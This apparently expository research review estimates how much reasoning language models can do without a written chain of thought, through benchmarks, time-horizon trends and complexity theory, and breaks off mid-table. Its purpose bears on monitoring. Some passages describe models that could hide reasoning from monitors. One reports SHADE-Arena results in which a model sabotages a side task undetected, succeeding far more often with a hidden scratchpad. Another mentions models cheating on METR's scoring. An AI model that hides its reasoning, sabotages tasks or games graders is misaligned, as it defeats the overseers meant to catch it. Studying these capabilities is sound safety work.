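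The researchers call their estimate a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. Reasoning models normally write before they answer, so answering without writing is unfamiliar to them and may lower their scores. Better instructions or a different selection of questions could reveal more of their ability.

The follow-up provides some evidence for this. When the team added the numbers from 1 to 500 as filler after each question, Astra's score on competition maths rose about 12 percentage points from 77%. But filler doesn't always help. A list of only ten numbers lowered Astra's score on a test of strategic scheming by about 14 points.

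A model might also learn to hide reasoning in output that looks innocent. It could then do more reasoning than the answer-only test measures without a monitor noticing. Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models hide their reasoning, and they observe that some models write it out even when they don't need to.

"Lower bound" is a fair description if we consider only these limits on the test, but recall can make the horizon for reasoning look longer than it is. If GPT-5.5 remembered many of its answers, its horizon for reasoning alone could be shorter than three minutes.

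### GPT-6 Astra

The first figure for Astra came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI measured an answer-only horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3.6 minutes. UK AISI had limited time for its tests and warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which could have inflated the result.

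Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. One researcher wrote new questions that require recalling several facts in sequence, and gave them to both models without allowing written reasoning. One question was to name the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra answered it correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in none. Astra still failed some questions with more steps that a person who knew the facts could answer in less than two minutes.

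The follow-up to the June study also found large gains outside maths. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. These are some of the two models' scores when they answered immediately.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School maths problems (GSM1K) | 84% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
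| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Visual puzzles with an unknown rule (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

The test conditions weren't quite the same. The team gave Astra one attempt at each question instead of eight, with a new instruction to make the answer its first token. It also set Astra's reasoning effort to "low", though Astra produced virtually no reasoning tokens. The team doubts that these differences affect its conclusions. The gains on look-up chains and visual puzzles seem too large for a change of instruction to explain.

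Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because the collection has few tasks long enough to make the model fail. Astra scores at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 does so on four. The usual fit to the short-answer benchmarks gives Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the 95% interval starts at 13 minutes and extends far beyond the longest task in the collection.

To get a more plausible figure, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take a person from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This reduced the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The result depends on how many imaginary benchmarks the team adds and how long their tasks are. With only three, whose tasks take 4, 8 and 16 hours, the central estimate is 43 minutes, with an interval from 10 minutes to about 5 hours. Across all the combinations the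 team tried, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

In the discussion of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail all such tasks. Given Astra's results on the longest tasks in the collection, they wouldn't have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. They preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined answer-only horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes. One of the researchers replied that the usual curve isn't informative either when a model passes nearly everything. He thought it was reasonable to assume Astra would fail some very long tasks, since it does badly even on short puzzles such as KenKen and sudoku, but he conceded that the method wasn't very principled.

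The lower limit is much better supported than the upper one. It stays between about 6 and 11 minutes whichever imaginary benchmarks the team adds, while the upper limit ranges from 28 minutes to 219 hours. Even the lower limit is an average over a wide range of abilities. The team could estimate separate horizons for 16 benchmarks, and these range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for SHADE-Arena without the agent's reasoning. Half are below about four minutes. These 16 exclude the benchmarks on which Astra gets nearly everything right, so they probably understate its ability.

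If Astra's horizon is at least 15 minutes, horizons have doubled more than twice in the roughly five months since GPT-5.5. The June trend implied less than half a doubling in that time and a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028.

Astra is much less reliable on questions of this length than a 50% horizon might suggest. With the ten imaginary benchmarks included, its 80% horizon without written reasoning is only about a minute and a half, roughly a twelfth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that with written reasoning, the 80% horizon is usually about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that holds for Astra, the ratio between its horizons with and without written reasoning would be about two and a half times as large at 80% reliability as at 50%.

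## How much does written reasoning add on the same tasks?

Several groups have tested the same model on the same questions with and without a chain of thought, but nearly all of them report accuracy instead of time horizons. Their results are good evidence about which kinds of task benefit from written reasoning, but much weaker evidence about the size of the time-horizon ratio.

### Tests inside four AI companies

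METR's Frontier Risk Report covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between mid-February and mid-March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models and the models' raw chains of thought. METR concluded that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. As part of the evidence, its *Progress Report* (2026) lists how the models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning.

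METR also had information about how the companies designed their models. It concluded that none of the four companies' most capable models could do long serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, without a chain of thought. Benchmark scores alone couldn't have established this, since a model might do badly at answering immediately just because it has had little practice.

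The companies could redact details from what METR published, and they could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of their non-public information. METR says it left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

The conclusion applies to models from early 2026, almost six months before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a later METR report based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic. That report is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, and isn't a repeat of the four-company assessment.

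### Converting a lag into a ratio

METR expresses the gap on maths problems as a lag, which a tester can read directly from benchmark scores without timing people on the problems. If the lag L is between one and a half and two years, the ratio R = 2^(L/Dc) depends heavily on Dc, the doubling time of the with-CoT horizon.

| Doubling time of the with-CoT horizon | Ratio for a lag of 1.5 years | Ratio for a lag of 2 years |
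|---|---|---|
| 365 days | about 3 | 4 |
| 182 days | about 8 | about 16 |
| 120 days | about 24 | about 68 |
| 89 days | about 71 | about 295 |

The doubling time has such a large effect because halving it squares the ratio. Ward and colleagues use 182 days, a figure from METR's original study. The 89-day figure is METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time since 2024.

Both figures come from collections of mostly software tasks, so neither is suitable for calculating a lag in maths. That calculation requires the doubling time for maths problems over the same one and a half to two years. This doubling time could be shorter than the one for software, because developers can check many maths answers automatically and so train models on large numbers of problems. It could also be longer, if models were already good at maths when the period began.

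Greenblatt estimates that Claude Opus 4.5's answer-only horizon in maths is 3.5 minutes. Its horizon with written reasoning would be 28 minutes if the ratio is 8, and more than 17 hours if the ratio is 295. Timing skilled people on maths problems that take between a few minutes and a few days would show which ratio is closer.

Sudden progress can also distort a lag. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, a year and a half before METR's assessment. If the best scores with written reasoning jumped then, a wide range of answer-only scores would all correspond to that date. An answer-only model could then improve a good deal and still match the same date, so its lag would keep growing as time passed.

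### Why a gap in accuracy isn't a ratio

A difference in accuracy is even harder to convert into a ratio of time horizons. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on GSM8K's school maths problems. The model got 85% right with a chain of thought and 9% without one.

Suppose, to simplify, that every problem takes a person the same time, T. Rearranging the logistic curve gives the horizon of a model that gets a share p of the problems right:

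50% horizon = T × 2^(ln(p/(1 − p)) / b)

Dividing the horizon with written reasoning by the horizon without it cancels T, but the ratio still depends on the slopes. LLaMA's scores give a ratio of about 107 if both curves have a slope b of 0.6, and about 23 if both have a slope of 0.9. The ratio is about 44 if the slopes are those of the invented model from earlier, 0.6 with written reasoning and 0.9 without it.

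Estimating a curve's slope requires tasks of several known lengths. Real benchmarks mix short and long problems, so their average scores also depend on the mix.

The same gap can also correspond to very different ratios. If both curves have a slope of 0.6, a rise from 40% to 60% means the horizon grew by a factor of about 2.5. A rise from 79% to 99% is also 20 percentage points, but it means the horizon grew by a factor of about 44. A score of 0% or 100% gives no finite horizon.

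### What a model can't do without its chain

Some tasks may be impossible for any model that answers without writing out its reasoning, however well it is trained. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for transformers.

He and colleagues treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. The circuit's depth is the longest path from input to output. The model processes tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so a longer question makes the circuit wider but not deeper. They call a circuit shallow if its depth doesn't grow with the length of the input, and they define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it.

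Running a model a fixed number of times in a row is still a shallow computation. Three passes are three times as deep as one, but the depth doesn't grow with the length of the question. A chain of thought can exceed this limit because the model can write more tokens for longer problems, and each token adds another pass.

Suppose a tester lets a model finish its chain of thought, then replaces it with filler or a copy of the question. The replacement contains none of the model's work, so the model has to compute its answer from the question in a fixed number of passes. Its accuracy therefore can't be higher than the task's ceiling. This holds for every transformer, however it was trained, because the proof depends only on what the architecture can compute.

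He and colleagues prove two further results. First, if a model beats the ceiling, no shallow computation could have written chains close to its own, so the steps in those chains must build on one another. Second, once the chain is complete, a single pass is enough to read the answer from it. Neither result requires the chain to be readable or to reflect the model's motives, so a model could do all of its serial work in text that people don't understand.

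The clearest example is a puzzle in which an object starts in one of 60 orientations and the model has to name its final orientation after a listed sequence of rotations. Guessing succeeds about 1.7% of the time. He and colleagues assume that no shallow circuit can solve this puzzle exactly. If that is true, no shallow circuit can do noticeably better than guessing when the list is long enough.

Small transformers trained to write the orientation after each rotation solved every list, up to the longest, which had 128 rotations. When the researchers erased the written chain of thought, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

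The theorem applies only to inputs that are long enough, and the required length depends on the model. Without a chain of thought, the small transformers could keep track of about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The ceiling therefore doesn't translate into a maximum number of minutes for the answer-only horizon, which can be longer for a deeper model.

### Erasing the chain in open models

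He and colleagues also tested four openly available reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They let each model finish its chain of thought on maths problems, then replaced the chain with filler of the same length and made the model answer immediately.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, this lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, was the only one tested on the AIME, a harder competition for school students. Its accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 points on the 2025 ones.

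Removing the chain of thought lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by roughly the same amount for all four models. Without it, accuracy ranged from 13% to 33%, and the largest model scored highest. He et al. conclude that a larger model solves more problems in one pass, but the number of problems for which it needs the chain doesn't fall.

The comparison across model sizes is a little uneven. The three smaller models are versions of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model, and the two smallest could write only half as many reasoning tokens as the others. The researchers also tested some Qwen3 models after further training them, which allows a comparison within one family.

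| Qwen3 model after further training | With its chain | With an empty chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 87% | 28% | 59 points |
| 8 billion parameters | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| 14 billion parameters | 87% | 34% | 53 points |

Here the gap narrows slightly as the models get larger. But the smallest model was trained with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct, and its results cover only 200 of the 500 problems. The three models also trained for different numbers of steps, so the table is weak evidence that size narrows the gap, though it makes a constant gap look less certain.

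Partial chains show more about what the models use the text for. When Qwen3-32B had only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME problems, it got 33% right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of those half-chains. With three quarters of the chain, it got 60% right, and the answer appeared in 68%. It seems the model could do little of the remaining work in its forward passes.

Shuffling the sentences in the chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model only had to find the sentence that gave the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain.

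However, a large loss doesn't prove that a task needs a chain. The researchers gave Qwen3 models two variants of the rotation puzzle that a shallow circuit can solve, and erasing the chain reduced accuracy to about chance on these too. Counting marked items also has a shallow solution, but Qwen3-32B lost 2 points on that task when the text was short and 80 points when it was longer.

He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on these tasks, and they acknowledge that they were wrong. The models had learned to work through the puzzles step by step and didn't use the available shortcut. Some of the loss on MATH-500 and the AIME may have the same explanation. If so, different training could raise answer-only scores without changing the models' design.

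### Which tasks gain the most

Written reasoning helps most with problems that require calculation or a series of dependent steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reported benefits mainly in maths and symbolic tasks, and newer comparisons broadly agree.

Mehrafarin and Konstas compared accuracy with and without written reasoning on 25 tasks, using LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Written reasoning raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% for LLaMA and from 52% to 77% for Qwen. These are the average gains for each type of task, calculated from the paper's scores.

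| Type of task | Number of tasks | Gain for LLaMA | Gain for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | 60 points | 62 points |
| Order of events and tracking changes | 6 | 26 points | 38 points |
| Logic | 6 | 27 points | 22 points |
| Space and geometry | 2 | 21 points | 19 points |
| Language | 4 | 7 points | 8 points |
| Causes, common sense and knowledge | 4 | 3 points | 1 point |

Written reasoning helped Qwen most on multi-step arithmetic, raising its score by 87 points from 2%. Qwen and LLaMA both did worse with written reasoning when they had to recommend a film or pick a humorous alteration of a name. LLaMA's score on film recommendations fell from 63% to 53%.

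A small gain can mean that the task is too hard for the model even with written reasoning. On logic puzzles about the order of several objects, LLaMA gained 23 points with three objects but only 12 with seven. The longer puzzles presumably need more reasoning, but LLaMA's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 74% to 42%, leaving less room for a gain. Qwen did better on a different task, in which the model has to say who ends up with which object after a series of swaps. With seven objects, it scored 74% with written reasoning and 13%, about chance, without it.

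Chains of thought may also be longer than necessary. Mehrafarin and Konstas turned a model's internal state once, just before it started its answer, towards a direction they had calculated for that question. Accuracy rose to 85% for LLaMA and 86% for Qwen, and the models wrote only about 19 tokens per question, compared with averages of 197 and 245 in their normal chains.

These results don't show that the models could have done as well on their own. To find each direction, the researchers had the model write a full chain, then used the correct answer to identify which internal states in the chain were helpful. When they averaged the directions for a task and applied the average to every question, accuracy was no better than with immediate answers. The models also wrote short intermediate steps when an answer required calculation, so the high scores aren't answer-only scores.

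These two models are small and fairly old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a benchmark on which extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. In 72 of its subject areas, many of them involving simple facts or general knowledge, reasoning brings little or no improvement.

How much written reasoning helps also depends on how many facts a model has to combine. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) compares Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. The models do about equally well in both modes on questions about single facts, but thinking helps substantially when they have to connect several. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on chains of look-ups suggests that some newer models need less help connecting facts, at least when the chains are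 short.

Written reasoning sometimes makes models worse at tasks that involve individual letters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B on such tasks. Reasoning makes Qwen3.6 worse at recognising palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, and makes almost no difference to Gemma4. Models already do nearly perfectly on several of the tasks without it, so reasoning has little room to help.

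Written reasoning also helps little when the hard part is perception, since a model that misreads a chart can reason about it at length and still be wrong. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compares direct answers with written reasoning on questions about images. It finds that reasoning has little effect on perception tasks or makes performance worse, and suggests that the extra steps may distract the model.

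Working out what other people believe is closer to what a scheming model would need to do, since it would have to predict what a monitor would notice. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with other models from the same series on three tests of this ability. The reasoning models do better on one test, worse on another in every pairing, and worse on the third in most pairings. But the models in each pair differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

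Adding maths problems to a mixed set of tasks would therefore tend to raise its ratio, while questions about images or simple facts would tend to lower it. A single ratio may be weak evidence about the kind of planning that worries safety researchers.

### Written reasoning and sabotage

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports sabotage results from a version of SHADE-Arena in which the model has to complete a harmful side task alongside its main job without arousing the suspicion of another model monitoring it. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the model's written reasoning, and in 16% without it.

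In these figures, written reasoning appears to add almost nothing to sabotage, possibly because the monitor could read the extended thinking. Reasoning in text could help Opus 4.6 plan but also reveal the secret task, which the model mentioned in its thinking in 26% of cases.

Anthropic also gave Opus 4.6 a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't see, and its success rate rose to 46%, compared with 16% without thinking. This difference is a better guide to how much planning in text helps the model, though Anthropic considers the hidden scratchpad less realistic than the other conditions. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with a hidden scratchpad but succeeded in 26% of attempts without thinking, so planning in text helped the newer model more on this test.

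## Is the ratio rising or falling?

The ratio probably rose until spring 2026. Ward and colleagues compared their answer-only horizons with METR's with-CoT horizons and found that the two grew at similar rates until GPT-4's release in March 2023. After that, the with-CoT horizon grew about twice as fast as the answer-only horizon. GPT-6 Astra came out after their study and can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, so the ratio may have fallen since.

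At the doubling times they compare, 182 days with chain-of-thought and 373 days without it, the ratio doubles about every 355 days.

This yearly doubling is an average, and the growth rate probably changed partway through. If the two horizons grew at similar rates before GPT-4, the ratio hardly changed in those years and nearly all of the rise came later. Doubling every 355 days would multiply the ratio by almost 150 from early 2019 to early 2026, but by only about 9 from GPT-4's release to April 2026. The true rise could be anywhere between these figures, because the ratio may have grown faster than average after GPT-4.

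The evidence for the early years is limited. Many older models are no longer available, and one of the researchers said in the online discussion that they tested the closest public models instead. A reader also noted that the main trend leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### How certain is the rise?

The 95% interval for the answer-only doubling time, 167 to 691 days, doesn't rule out a falling ratio. At 167 days, the answer-only horizon grows slightly faster than the with-CoT horizon, and the ratio halves in about 2,000 days. At 691 days, the ratio doubles about every 247 days.

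A fall before Astra is still unlikely on these figures. About 2.5% of the team's repeated calculations gave a doubling time below 167 days, the lower end of the 95% interval. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, about 5% gave a doubling time below 182 days, the point below which the ratio would fall. This estimate treats the 182 days as exact, so it somewhat overstates the certainty of the rise.

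The trend in reasoning tokens also suggests that answer-only ability grew more slowly than with-CoT ability. The reasoning-token horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval from 341 to 571 days. These figures can't be used directly in the growth rule, because a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily take o3-mini twice as many tokens. But if the two central estimates describe the same progress, the low end of the interval, 341 days, corresponds to about 291 days in human time, which is still well above 182 days.

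The ratio also rises if we use each subject's own answer-only trend. The answer-only horizon doubles every 246 days in the fastest-growing subject, where the ratio would double every 700 days, and every 387 days in the slowest, where the ratio would double every 344 days. These figures assume that the with-CoT horizon doubles every 182 days in every subject. METR reports similar exponential trends outside software, though with horizons of very different lengths, so the assumption is reasonable but not exact.

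The result is much less certain if we use only the questions with measured human times. The interval for those questions runs from 166 to 1,883 days, so the ratio could be doing anything from halving in about 1,900 days to doubling every 200 days.

### Choosing the with-CoT trend

The with-CoT trend depends heavily on the years it covers. In its January 2026 update, METR gives a doubling time of about 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Ward and colleagues use 182 days. The table shows how the ratio changes when we combine each of these four doubling times with Ward and colleagues' answer-only estimates.

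| With-CoT doubling time | Answer-only: 167 days | Answer-only: 373 days | Answer-only: 691 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 days (since 2019) | halves in about 1,100 days | doubles in about 418 days | doubles in about 276 days |
| 182 days (used by Ward and colleagues) | halves in about 2,000 days | doubles in about 355 days | doubles in about 247 days |
| 131 days (since 2023) | doubles in about 608 days | doubles in about 202 days | doubles in about 162 days |
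| 89 days (since 2024) | doubles in about 191 days | doubles in about 117 days | doubles in about 102 days |

With the central answer-only estimate, the ratio doubles every fourteen months or every four months, depending on which with-CoT trend is used. In the last two rows, a fall in the ratio is also no longer possible.

The last row is not a reliable estimate of the current rate because it combines a with-CoT trend that starts in 2024 with an answer-only trend fitted to models from a much longer period. If answer-only progress also sped up after 2024, the long trend would not show it. For example, if the answer-only horizon had doubled every 120 days since 2024, the ratio would have doubled about every 344 days rather than every 117 days.

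The 197-day trend better matches an answer-only trend that starts in 2019. If the main answer-only trend leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, most of its data come from later years, and the 131-day trend may be the closer match. The ratio rises in both cases, but about twice as fast in the second case.

We can roughly estimate the recent trend from two models. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has an answer-only horizon of roughly 0.9 minutes, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has one of about 3 minutes, which means the horizon doubled about every 400 days. Combined with METR's 89-day doubling time, this suggests that the ratio doubled about every 115 days between these models. A trend through two points is weak evidence, but it shows no sign that answer-only progress had sped up before Astra.

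The 89-day doubling time may be too short. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a reader pointed out that some METR staff thought measurement noise had raised the 50% horizons of recent models. The post also predicts that growth in the with-CoT horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to a doubling every seven months. If that happened while the answer-only horizon kept doubling every 373 days, the ratio would double about every 500 days.

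The ratio's growth rate also depends on METR's choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. With an answer-only doubling time of 373 days, this shortens the ratio's doubling time from about 296 days to 202.

### Dividing one published horizon by another

Claude Opus 4.5 has published time horizons both with and without written reasoning. METR's January 2026 figure, with reasoning, is 320 minutes on software tasks, and Greenblatt's answer-only figure is 3.5 minutes on maths problems. The ratio between them is about 91, but the two tests differ in at least four ways besides written reasoning.

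The most obvious difference is the tasks, since Opus 4.5 could be much better at software than at maths, or the reverse.

METR's agents also have tools and can try again until they reach a time or token limit, while Greenblatt's test allows only an immediate answer.

The human times are for different groups of people and were obtained differently. METR mostly timed professionals, while Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take the median AIME participant. He thought the estimates were roughly reasonable but said measured times would be better.

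Finally, the scoring differs. Maths answers are marked right or wrong, whereas METR runs each software task six times, looks for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and changes their scores where necessary.

The with-CoT horizon is also very uncertain. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon, using an earlier set of tasks, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Dividing the ends of that interval by the answer-only horizon of 3.5 minutes gives ratios from 31 to 350, before allowing for any error in the answer-only horizon.

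Other models have the same problem or lack one of the two horizons.

| Model | With-CoT horizon on METR's software tasks | Answer-only horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0 or 9.2 minutes, depending on the testing platform | about 0.9 minutes (mixed subjects) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 3.5 minutes (maths) |
| GPT-5.5 | none as of May 2026 | about 3 minutes (mixed subjects) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no reliable figure | 3.6 minutes (maths) |
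| GPT-6 Astra | none found as of early October 2026 | 8 minutes to an hour (mixed subjects); 30.9 minutes (maths) |

None of these models had both horizons measured on the same tasks, but this is less of a problem for estimating the ratio's growth rate than for estimating the ratio itself. If METR's software tasks always made the with-CoT horizon three times as long as it would be on the answer-only tasks, every ratio would be three times too large, but the growth rate would be correct. The growth rate would be wrong only if the mismatch changed over time, for instance because developers trained newer models especially heavily on software.

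### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the strongest reason to think the ratio has recently fallen. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a likely answer-only horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, which is 5 to 13 times as long as that of GPT-5.5, from roughly five months earlier.

The ratio stays the same only if the with-CoT horizon grows by the same factor as the no-CoT horizon. Growing fivefold in five months would require doubling about every 65 days, and growing thirteenfold would require doubling about every 40 days. The fastest trend METR has published is a doubling every 89 days.

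The next table shows how the ratio would have changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra if the with-CoT horizon had followed one of METR's trends for 150 days. A value of 0.5 means the ratio halved.

| Astra's answer-only horizon | Compared with GPT-5.5 | Change in the ratio if with-CoT doubles every 89 days | Change if it doubles every 182 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 2.7 times | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| 15 minutes | 5 times | 0.64 | 0.35 |
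| 40 minutes | 13 times | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 60 minutes | 20 times | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The ratio falls in every case except the one that combines the shortest horizon for Astra with the fastest with-CoT trend. But the table assumes that Astra's with-CoT horizon follows the trend. A model that makes an unusual jump without CoT might also make one with CoT, and nobody seems to have published a with-CoT horizon for Astra that could settle the question.

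OpenAI reports maths horizons without CoT from the UK AI Security Institute for two models, and these also suggest that the ratio is falling. The horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, a factor of 8.6. The with-CoT horizon would take about nine months to grow that much if it doubled every 89 days, but METR reported on Sol in June 2026 and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. However, the comparison covers only maths, and Astra's figure may be too high.

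Other ways of analysing Astra's results give a smaller jump. The estimate of its horizon without CoT falls from 15 to 40 minutes to 9.2 minutes if it excludes benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied from question to question. The researchers think 9.2 minutes is probably too low, because the exclusion removes the tasks Astra does best. Even with this lower estimate, the with-CoT horizon would have to double about every 93 days to keep the ratio level, which is close to METR's fastest trend.

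The notes to the team's results also suggest comparing GPT-5.5's three minutes with Astra's typical horizon on a single benchmark, which is about four minutes (the median of the listed values). This comparison is unfair to Astra, because GPT-5.5's figure includes the benchmarks that GPT-5.5 has nearly mastered, while Astra's excludes those that Astra has nearly mastered. The comparison would also imply that answer-only ability had hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's large average gain in accuracy.

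Even if the ratio fell with Astra, it is probably still higher than GPT-4o's was in 2024. An answer-only horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra is about 17 to 44 times GPT-4o's. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated a with-CoT horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. If Astra can match that, its with-CoT horizon is at least 104 times the longer of the two figures for GPT-4o and at least 160 times the shorter. Astra's ratio would then be at least two to ten times GPT-4o's.

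This would mean that the ratio rose steeply for about two years and then lost part of that gain with a single model, which isn't enough to establish a trend. If OpenAI's next models return to the old rate of answer-only progress, the ratio could start rising again from a lower level. If they continue at close to Astra's rate, the ratio will keep falling unless with-CoT progress also speeds up.

### When the tests run out of long tasks

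A ratio can also seem to fall because the with-CoT test lacks long enough tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and this applies to the strongest models it has tested. According to Metavert, the interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A few chance successes or failures on those tasks could move the horizon by many hours.

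Suppose a model has a with-CoT horizon of 16 hours and an answer-only horizon of 3 minutes, a ratio of 320. If its successors follow the trends of Ward and colleagues, then after 373 days the with-CoT horizon is about 66 hours and the answer-only horizon is 6 minutes, so the ratio has roughly doubled to about 660. But if the tester can't measure anything above 16 hours and reports that figure again, the ratio appears to have halved to 160.

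Metavert reports that METR couldn't produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's results ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR presumably got the low figure by counting those runs as failures and the high figure by counting them as successes.

The high figure is about 25 times the low one, so the choice of scoring rule alone could change Sol's ratio by a factor of about 25. At one doubling every 355 days, the ratio would take about four and a half years to grow that much. A tester who changed the scoring rule between two models could create a large rise or fall in the ratio unrelated to written reasoning.

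Astra is also close to a ceiling on the answer-only tests, and a ceiling there has the opposite effect. If testers can't detect further progress at answering without written reasoning, the measured answer-only horizon stops growing, and the ratio looks higher than it is.

When a model reaches a test's ceiling, it's safer to report a limit than a single value. If the with-CoT horizon is at least 16 hours and the answer-only horizon is 19 minutes, the ratio is at least about 50. This could show a rise if an earlier ratio on the same tasks was clearly below 50. It couldn't show a fall from 91, because the true value might be 50 or 500. If testers know only the minimum for both horizons, they can't put any limit on the ratio.

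Measuring the ratio at 80% reliability may avoid part of the problem until testers have longer tasks. With written reasoning, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would typically have an 80% horizon of about three hours, and METR has many more tasks around that length. Astra's answer-only 80% horizon also depends much less on the imaginary benchmarks than its 50% horizon does. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, adding the ten imaginary benchmarks cuts the 50% horizon to about an eighth but raises the 80% horizon only from 1 minute to 1.5 minutes. The 80% horizon still has a wide interval, from 29 seconds to 4.5 minutes with the imaginary benchmarks included.

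## What moves the two horizons as models scale?

The answer-only horizon depends on how much a model can do in one or a few forward passes. The with-CoT horizon also depends on how many passes the model can link by writing. Some ways of improving a model lengthen one horizon much more than the other, and some design changes would let a model link its passes without writing anything.

### Why writing a token extends a computation

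Suppose a question describes five cups in a row and lists a series of rearrangements, such as moving the first cup to the end. To name the final order, a model has to apply each rearrangement to the result of the previous one.

A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 layers of sequential work between reading the question and answering, however long the question is.

The model can save layers by merging neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. This way, 64 rearrangements take six rounds instead of 64. But doubling the list adds another round, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the model has layers.

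With chain-of-thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement. The next pass takes in that order at the first layer and has only one more rearrangement to apply. A 60-layer model that writes 500 tokens can run up to 30,000 layers in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing down an intermediate result as resetting its depth to zero.

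Later passes can also use the internal results of earlier passes, but each layer can only read results from lower layers, so this doesn't reset the depth.

### What the theorems prove

Two groups of researchers have worked out how much chain-of-thought adds, in theory, to what transformers can solve. They describe these abilities with complexity classes, which group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input.

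TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs true when at least half of its inputs are true. AC⁰ is defined the same way but without MAJORITY gates, and its circuits can't compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

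L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of n. P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. P/poly contains those that circuits with polynomially many gates can solve, with no limit on depth. Regular languages are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading the input once. Checking the final order of the cups is a problem of this kind.

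Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li and colleagues studied which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve when it is allowed to write a given number of tokens before answering.

| Tokens written before the answer | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ (from earlier work) | only problems in AC⁰ |
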